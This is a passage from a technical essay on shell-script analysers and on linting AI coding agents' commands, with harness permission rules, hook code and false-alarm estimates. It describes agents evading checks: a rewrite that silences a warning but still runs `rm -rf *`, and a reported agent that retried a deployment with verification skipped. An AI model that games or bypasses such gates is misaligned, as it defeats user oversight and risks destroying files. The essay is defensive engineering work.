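Lazarek and colleagues designed SaSh's bug classes around the same programs they tested it on, and they checked for false positives only on the repaired versions. Their sample output for the Steam script lists the deletion of `/*`, followed by the line "... more warnings". They do not state how many more warnings there were or whether those warnings were correct, and a user would have to read them all.

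The 70 new bugs that SaSh found in 44 open-source projects are better evidence, because nobody had designed the tool around those scripts. Lazarek and colleagues checked each bug by hand and reported it, and the projects had accepted 27 of the fixes when the team wrote its paper. Most of these bugs do not threaten files. For example, those in vLLM, which runs language models, keep a script from detecting failures, and one in PyTorch stops a test environment from starting.

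According to the descriptions in the paper's appendix, 22 of the 70 bugs could make a script delete the wrong thing, and 12 of those are in a single project, the P4 compiler. All 22 involve missing or misplaced quotes or spaces in a path. ShellCheck warns about unquoted variables and command substitutions, so it may well have reported many of these bugs, but Lazarek and colleagues don't say whether it did. The new bugs therefore show that SaSh works on unfamiliar scripts, but not that it finds dangerous deletions in those scripts that ShellCheck would miss.

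SaSh completely analysed 77 of 119 other scripts within a second and 110 within a minute, but three were still unfinished after an hour. An incomplete analysis can still find bugs, as it did in the Steam script, but if it finds none, that is little evidence that the script has none.

Lazarek and colleagues write that they will release SaSh and their test data under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence. So far, only the people who built SaSh appear to have tested it.

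### What only a check at run time can know

An analyser could remove some of the uncertainty by inspecting the machine. Shseer has an option to do this. For example, it can analyse a script for the directory in which the user is about to run it, instead of treating the current directory as unknown. For a script that runs immediately, this seems better than relying on assumptions about all possible machines.

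Analysis done before a script runs can't find facts that don't exist yet. The output of `latest-backup` isn't known until that program finishes, and whether a copy succeeds may depend on how much disk space another program uses in the meantime. A glob can also match a file created after the analysis.

A check inside the script can use the real values. If a script should only ever delete directories below `/srv/cache`, it can test for that immediately before the deletion:

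```
target=$(realpath -- "${dir:?}") || exit
case $target in
  /srv/cache/?*) rm -r -- "$target" ;;
  *) echo "refusing to delete $target" >&2; exit 1 ;;
esac
```

The first line stops the script if `dir` is empty or `realpath` fails, and otherwise replaces any symbolic links in the path with their targets. The `case` then allows the deletion only if the result is below `/srv/cache`. If `dir` is a link to `/home/alice`, the deletion does not run. Some commands have such a check built in. For example, `mv -n` does not overwrite an existing file.

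The 2025 proposal would extend such checks to scripts written without them. Lazarek and colleagues imagine a command called `verify` that sits between a downloaded installation script and the shell. With the option `--no-RW ~/mine`, it would try to establish before the script runs that the script neither reads nor changes anything in `~/mine`. Where this could not be established in advance, `verify` would monitor the running script and stop it before it read or changed anything there.

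SaSh missed only one documented bug, in another version of `debootstrap`, and most run-time checks would have missed it too. With the option `--print-debs`, the program prints the list of packages it would install and then deletes the target directory that the user named. Someone who only wanted to see the list could lose a directory full of files. SaSh gave no warning because many scripts delete a directory named by the user, and the user usually wants that.

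## Should an agent harness lint each command before running it?

A harness could run ShellCheck on every command an AI model writes and block any that triggers a warning. This is easy to build, but at ShellCheck's default settings it would block far more harmless commands than dangerous ones. The check makes more sense when it covers only a few selected warnings and the harness sends the message back to the model. It also makes more sense for scripts that an agent saves to disk before running them.

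### What coding agents check now

Coding agents already check commands before running them, but they mostly check which program each command starts. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow a command, block it or require a prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code splits a line at operators such as `&&` and `;`, and in its Manual mode it runs the line without a prompt only if every part is allowed to run without one. A rule that blocks `rm` also applies to an `rm` inside a loop or a command substitution. Claude Code prompts the user if it can't parse a line or if the line is longer than 10,000 characters.

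Microsoft's Visual Studio Code has similar rules. According to *Manage approvals and permissions*, it runs common read-only commands automatically but needs approval for `rm`. Google's Gemini CLI compares commands with prefixes or regular expressions. By default, according to its *Policy engine*, it also prompts for any command with a redirection, even if a rule allows the command. A user would therefore at least see `sort names.txt > names.txt` before it empties the file. The editor Zed also matches commands against regular expressions.

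Codex's rules cover fewer commands than they seem to. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by operators such as `&&`. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard or a redirection, Codex compares its rules with the whole line, as a single argument of `bash -lc`. A rule that forbids `rm -rf` therefore applies to `rm -rf build` but not to `rm -rf build/*`. OpenAI calls this conservative because the rules only govern what may run outside Codex's sandbox, and a rule that allows a command doesn't apply to such a line either. But the lines that Codex doesn't split are the ones in which an expansion can go wrong.

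The documents from OpenAI, Visual Studio Code and Gemini CLI do not mention ShellCheck. Some harness developers parse shell code for purposes other than linting. @cramforce recommends the shell just-bash to them because it can list the commands in a script, so a harness can ask the user to approve those commands.

Claude Code has one built-in check that resembles a linter's. It looks for `rm` and `rmdir` commands that target what Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls a critical path. These paths include the root directory and everything directly below it, the user's home directory, and the agent's working directory with all its parents. The check also covers a wildcard or trailing slash directly after a variable, for the same reason as ShellCheck's SC2115.

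The table compares the two sets of rules for an agent working in `~/projects/app`. The results follow from the documented rules, not from test runs.

| Command | ShellCheck warning about deletion | Critical path in Claude Code? |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~` | none | yes |
| `rm -rf ~/projects` | none | yes |
| `rm -rf /opt` | none | yes |
| `rm -rf "$dir"/*` | SC2115 | yes |
| `rm -rf "/home/$user"` | SC2115 | no |
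| `rm -rf /usr/local` | SC2114 | no |
| `rm -rf ~/photos` | none | no |

Claude Code's check catches more of the accidents that agents have had than ShellCheck does, including both deletions of a home directory described earlier. This is partly because the harness has access to the agent's working directory and ShellCheck does not. ShellCheck also covers a few system directories and some paths ending in a variable, which Claude Code's check misses, but neither has a rule for `~/photos`.

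Claude Code asks the user to approve the removal in Manual mode, and even in the mode that skips nearly all other prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, decides instead. Auto mode launched in March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) and is now the usual starting mode on several of Anthropic's plans.

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's earlier commands, so it can compare a deletion with what the user asked for. Its default rules block commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. They also block `git clean -fd`, and they block a command like `rm -rf "$dir"` if `dir` isn't assigned anywhere in the part of the conversation the classifier receives. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and gives the classifier the result. ShellCheck has none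 of this information. But the classifier can misjudge a command, and each check requires a round trip to a model.

### Connecting ShellCheck to Claude Code

Users who also want a linter can add one through a `PreToolUse` hook, a program that Claude Code runs before each command. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, the hook doesn't rely on the model choosing to run the linter, so it gives the user what Anthropic calls deterministic control.

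A Claude Code hook that returned ShellCheck's exit status unchanged would normally let flagged commands run, and would block a command only when ShellCheck couldn't process its input. According to Anthropic, a hook blocks a command by returning 2, and other non-zero values normally let the command run. ShellCheck returns 1 when it finds a problem and 2 when it can't process a file.

The hook also receives the command inside a JSON record, so it has to extract the text first. A small script can do both:

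```
#!/bin/bash
cmd=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command') || exit 2
if ! shellcheck --norc -s bash \
     -i SC2114,SC2115,SC2164 - <<< "$cmd" >&2; then
  exit 2
fi
```

`jq` reads the command from the record. ShellCheck then checks it for three problems: deletion of a system directory, a possibly empty variable in a path, and an unchecked `cd`. The `>&2` sends ShellCheck's findings to standard error, which Claude Code passes to the model as the reason for the block. If `jq` or ShellCheck is missing, the script returns 2 and blocks the command.

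A few failures still let commands through. If the hook times out, Claude Code cancels it and continues as if it had given no decision. The same happens if the hook never starts because its path in the settings is mistyped. Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to `block` to stop the command in both cases. With `-i`, ShellCheck probably returns 0 for a command it cannot parse, because the option hides the syntax error and ShellCheck skips its other checks.

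When ShellCheck finds no problem, the script returns 0 without printing anything, so Claude Code's usual permission rules still apply. A hook can also return an explicit "allow", which skips the prompt, but that would be a serious mistake here. ShellCheck gives no warning for `rm -rf ~/photos`, and `~/photos` isn't a critical path, so in Manual mode an "allow" would remove a person's only chance to stop the deletion.

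Checking a command should add little delay. ShellCheck runs on the user's machine and probably needs only a fraction of a second for one line. If each check took a tenth of a second, 100,000 checks would take less than three hours.

The hook is written for commands that run in Bash. Because the harness starts the shell, its developers can ensure this or pass the right dialect to ShellCheck. Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* states that commands run with `bash -c` on platforms other than Windows, so `-s bash` is correct on those platforms. Docker's *Shell Tool* describes a tool that detects and names the shell. If that shell is Zsh, ShellCheck has no suitable setting. Visual Studio Code has the same problem with its own rules because it parses Zsh commands with a Bash grammar, which it warns can miss differences.

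Docker's tool keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an SC2154 warning about an unassigned variable is almost certainly correct there. A harness that keeps one session open could avoid false SC2154 warnings by putting the assignments from previous calls above the command before passing it to ShellCheck.

### Which warnings should stop a command?

ShellCheck's severity levels are a poor guide to which commands to stop. The table shows how four settings handle five commands, where "stop" means that ShellCheck reports at least one finding.

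| Options | `ls` | `echo $PWD` | `cd src` | `t="old logs"; rm -r $t` | `rm -rf "$dir"/*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| `-s bash` | run | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| `-s bash -S warning` | run | run | stop | run | stop |
| `-s bash -i SC2114,SC2115` | run | run | run | run | stop |

Without `-s bash`, ShellCheck reports every command because none of them specifies a shell. With only that option, the harness blocks `echo $PWD`, which just prints the current directory. Raising the threshold to "warning" allows `echo $PWD`, but the harness still blocks `cd src`. It also lets the `old logs` mistake through, because SC2086, the check that catches it, is only rated "info".

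A harness could judge a finding better by checking which command it is in. ShellCheck's JSON output gives the line and column of each finding, and Claude Code and Visual Studio Code already split a line into separate commands. They could ignore SC2086 unless the unquoted variable is in a command that deletes or overwrites files, such as `rm`, `mv` or `cp`. They would then run `echo $PWD` and stop `rm -r $t`.

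SC2164, which flags an unchecked `cd`, is useful for `cd build; rm -rf *`, where the deletion is on the same line. For `cd src` alone, the warning adds nothing because the result shows whether `cd` failed before the model writes its next command. A gate could apply SC2164 only to lines with another command after the `cd`. The hook above doesn't do this, so it would annoy anyone whose agent changes directory often.

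### How many warnings would be false alarms?

Dangerous commands are rare, so most of a linter's alarms are false even if it flags only a small share of safe commands. Suppose an agent runs 100,000 commands, 100 of which would accidentally destroy something, and the linter stops 36% of the dangerous commands and 5% of the safe ones. It would stop 36 dangerous commands and 4,995 safe ones. The 36% is ShellCheck's result on the faulty scripts that Lazarek and colleagues collected, and the other rates and counts are assumptions.

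The gate then stops 36 dangerous commands and 4,995 safe ones. If *f* is the share of safe commands that it stops, the share of its alarms that are correct is

36 / (36 + 99,900 × *f*).

The result depends heavily on *f*:

| Safe commands stopped | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 36 | 0.2% (1 in 556) |
| 5% | 4,995 | 36 | 0.7% (1 in 140) |
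| 1% | 999 | 36 | 3.5% (1 in 29) |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 36 | 26% (about 1 in 4) |
| 0.036% | 36 | 36 | 50% (1 in 2) |

Half the alarms would be correct only if the gate stopped about one safe command in 2,800. Catching more dangerous commands helps much less than reducing false alarms. If the gate caught all 100 dangerous commands instead of 36 but still stopped 5% of the safe ones, only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

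The true value of *f* depends on the settings and the agent's habits. It is 100% if someone forgets `-s bash`, and it could be very low for a gate that reports only SC2114 and SC2115, because most commands don't delete anything recursively. Enabling fewer checks also catches fewer dangerous commands, so the 36 would fall along with the false alarms.

The 36% figure is probably too high for one-line commands, since it comes from tests that used scripts and were scored generously. ShellCheck has a relevant warning for at most one of the five Claude Code deletions described earlier.

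A clean result is weak evidence that a command is safe. In the example with 5%, the gate lets 94,969 commands run, and 64 of them are dangerous. That is about one in 1,480, compared with one in 1,000 before any check, so a command that passes is only about a third less likely to do damage. A user who stops reading commands because the linter checks them could easily end up worse off.

### Asking a person

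A person who takes ten seconds over each of the 5,031 alarms needs 14 hours to review them all, or about 23 minutes for each dangerous command stopped. On paper, this is reasonable, because most people would need longer than that to rebuild a lost home directory.

The calculation assumes that people read the last prompt as carefully as the first. In the example, they would see about 139 false alarms for every correct one, and the two kinds would look much the same, so people probably wouldn't stay attentive for long.

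*Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post, shows one way users respond to too many prompts. Its writer lets Claude Code run every Bash command except three blocked forms of `rm -rf`, and recommends this as a working configuration with "no friction". One post can't establish how common this is, but it shows how much protection a person may give up to avoid prompts.

It also shows how easy it is to get a short list of dangerous commands wrong. One of the three rules blocks `rm -rf ~`. Under Anthropic's matching rules, a pattern without an asterisk matches only that exact command, so this rule would not have blocked `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which deleted a Reddit user's home directory. Claude Code's own check for critical paths makes up for this gap. Another rule blocks `rm -rf /*`. Its writer meant the entries of the root directory, but Claude Code treats the asterisk as "any text", so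 the rule also blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`.

A linter is more useful in approval prompts that would appear anyway. Claude Code and Visual Studio Code normally ask before running `rm`. If the command is `rm -r $target`, the user can't tell from the prompt what `target` contains or that the shell may split its value into several arguments. Including ShellCheck's explanation would help the user without adding another prompt. Egghead, a site with programming lessons, shows that a hook requesting approval can set a field whose text Claude Code displays to the user.

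### Blocking the command

Agents often run with no user present to answer a prompt, and in those sessions a gate has to either allow a command or block it. Gemini CLI, for example, treats every rule that would prompt the user as a refusal when it runs unattended.

If the harness blocks a command without explaining why, the model may give up on a harmless cleanup or try the same thing another way. In the example, the harness would block 4,995 safe commands. Blocking still makes sense when a mistake would do serious damage and there is almost never a good reason to run the command. Few coding tasks require an agent to delete `/usr/local`, so SC2114 is a good candidate for blocking outside containers. This would stop mistakes like the stray space that made the Bumblebee installer delete `/usr`.

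SC2115 is less suitable for a block with no explanation. `rm -rf "$dir"/*` is a normal way to empty a directory and is easy to make safer, so the harness should tell the model how.

### Returning the warning to the model

A harness can block the command and give the model the linter's message, so the model can write a better version. This makes false alarms much less disruptive. If we assume a rewrite takes five seconds, 5,031 rewrites add about seven hours to 100,000 commands, or a quarter of a second per command. No person has to read the warnings, and repeated warnings don't make the model less attentive the way they do a person.

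ShellCheck's messages are specific enough for this purpose because they show where the problem is and often how to fix it. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent in most sessions receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Gemini CLI's rules can include an explanation, but a person has to write it in advance for each rule.

ShellCheck's advice is meant for scripts, so some of it needs adapting for a harness. If the harness keeps one shell open, for example, the hook should recommend `&&` after a `cd` instead of `|| exit`, which would close the shell.

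egghead gives a small demonstration of how a model reacts. Its hook blocks `echo` and gives the reason that Claude should always use `node -e` and `console.log`, which print text through JavaScript. When the user asks Claude to print "hello world" with `echo`, Claude tries `echo`, receives the reason, and immediately prints the same words in the recommended way. So the feedback reaches the model, and the model can follow it at once.

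That was a staged example with an exact replacement in the message, so it doesn't establish that models repair dangerous commands well. As intended, the model changed the form of the `echo` command and kept its effect, but with `rm` the effect may be the problem.

The following rewrites show the difference. All four would pass the hook above, which checks only for SC2114, SC2115 and SC2164.

| Original command | Rewritten command | Effect of the change |
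|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$dir"/*` | `rm -rf "${dir:?}"/*` | stops if `dir` is empty |
| `rm -rf "$dir"/*` | `rm -rf "$dir"` | also deletes hidden files and the directory itself |
| `cd build; rm -rf *` | `cd build && rm -rf *` | runs `rm` only if `cd` succeeds |
| `cd build; rm -rf *` | `cd build \|\| true; rm -rf *` | hides the failure and still runs `rm` |

In the second row, dropping `/*` removes the danger SC2115 warns about, but a program that keeps its settings in `build/.config` now loses them when `dir` is `build`. The last row is worse, because the command is as dangerous as before but no longer triggers a warning.

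A model can do this without intending harm, because the message describes an obstacle to finishing its task. Anthropic mentions an agent that retried a deployment command with an option that skips verification after the command failed a preliminary check. Auto mode is supposed to block that retry. A lint gate has no equivalent protection because it checks only the text of each new version.

Rewriting a safe command can make it destructive. If this happened in one rewrite in 500, for instance by dropping `/*`, the 4,995 false alarms would cause about ten accidents. The gate could prevent at most 36, and only if the model repaired all of those commands correctly. The one-in-500 rate is invented, but the risk is a good reason to keep the number of false alarms low even when no person has to read them.

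For a one-line deletion, it is often best to replace the variable with the actual path. Claude Code's classifier encourages this, because if it blocks `rm -rf "$dir"` when it can't tell what `dir` contains, the agent can try again with the full path. An empty variable can't turn `rm -rf /home/alice/projects/app/build` into a deletion from the root, and anyone who reads the command can see what it will delete. `${dir:?}` is better in a script that has to work for several directories, but it doesn't show the target. Either version can still name the wrong directory.

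Such a gate also needs a limit on repeated attempts, because some warnings have no good repair, such as SC2086 for a variable that holds several options and is meant to split. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, and the same limits seem reasonable for a linter. In an unattended session, the harness could drop the command and report it when the agent finishes.

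### Linting the scripts that an agent saves

Agents also write scripts to files and run them later. A gate that checks only commands then receives something like `bash clean.sh`, which contains no mistake. Claude Code's check for critical paths probably doesn't help either, because it examines the command and the `rm` is in the file. A linter can check the script file itself, which gives it much more to analyze than a single line does.

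The best time to check a script is between saving it and running it. A harness can do this with a hook that runs after the agent writes a file. The hook can't undo the write, but if it exits with code 2, Claude Code shows the hook's message to the model. The script hasn't run yet, so a warning causes little disruption and the model can still correct the script.

Stricter settings also make sense for scripts, because an agent writes far fewer scripts than commands and false alarms are less of a burden. The harness can keep the default threshold, which includes SC2086, and turn on the optional check for unassigned uppercase variables. ShellCheck's usual advice, including `|| exit`, is also correct in a script.

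Some existing tools lint code at a later stage. linthis' *AI Coding Agent Integration* describes a tool that checks code before the agent finishes its work and before a Git commit. That is a good time to improve code that other people will use, but it may be too late to prevent an accident, because the agent could already have run the script.

A hook for newly written files also misses scripts that the agent creates through the shell:

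```
cat > clean.sh << 'EOF'
cd build
rm -rf *
EOF
bash clean.sh
```

Here the agent creates the script with `cat` and runs it in the same call. ShellCheck treats everything between the two `EOF` markers as text for `cat`, so it doesn't warn about the unchecked `cd`. If `build` doesn't exist, the script deletes the contents of the current directory. A harness could require agents to create scripts with its file-writing tool so that it can lint them before they run.

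### Limiting the damage instead

A sandbox restricts which files a command can change, however the command is written. Visual Studio Code can apply one even to commands the user has approved, though the feature is still in preview. If the sandbox lets an agent write only to `~/projects/app`, then `rm -rf ~/photos` fails, and a deletion caused by an empty variable can't remove anything outside the project. A sandbox doesn't produce the false alarms that a linter does, but legitimate commands sometimes need files outside the project, and the user then has to extend the agent's access.

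The sandbox can't protect the project's own files, because the agent needs to change them. If the agent runs `t="old logs"; rm -r $t` inside the project, the sandbox lets it delete `old` and `logs` instead of `old logs`. ShellCheck can catch this mistake, since SC2086 warns about unquoted variables.

Checking the actual path just before the deletion, as in the earlier `realpath` example, catches some of the same problems. To do this for an agent's commands, the harness has to work out each command's real targets, which is difficult for anything more complicated than `rm` with a fixed path.

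Of these measures, only backups help after a deletion goes wrong. They should include untracked files and uncommitted changes, which Git can't restore. They also need to be stored somewhere the agent's account can't modify, unlike the Steam user's external drive.
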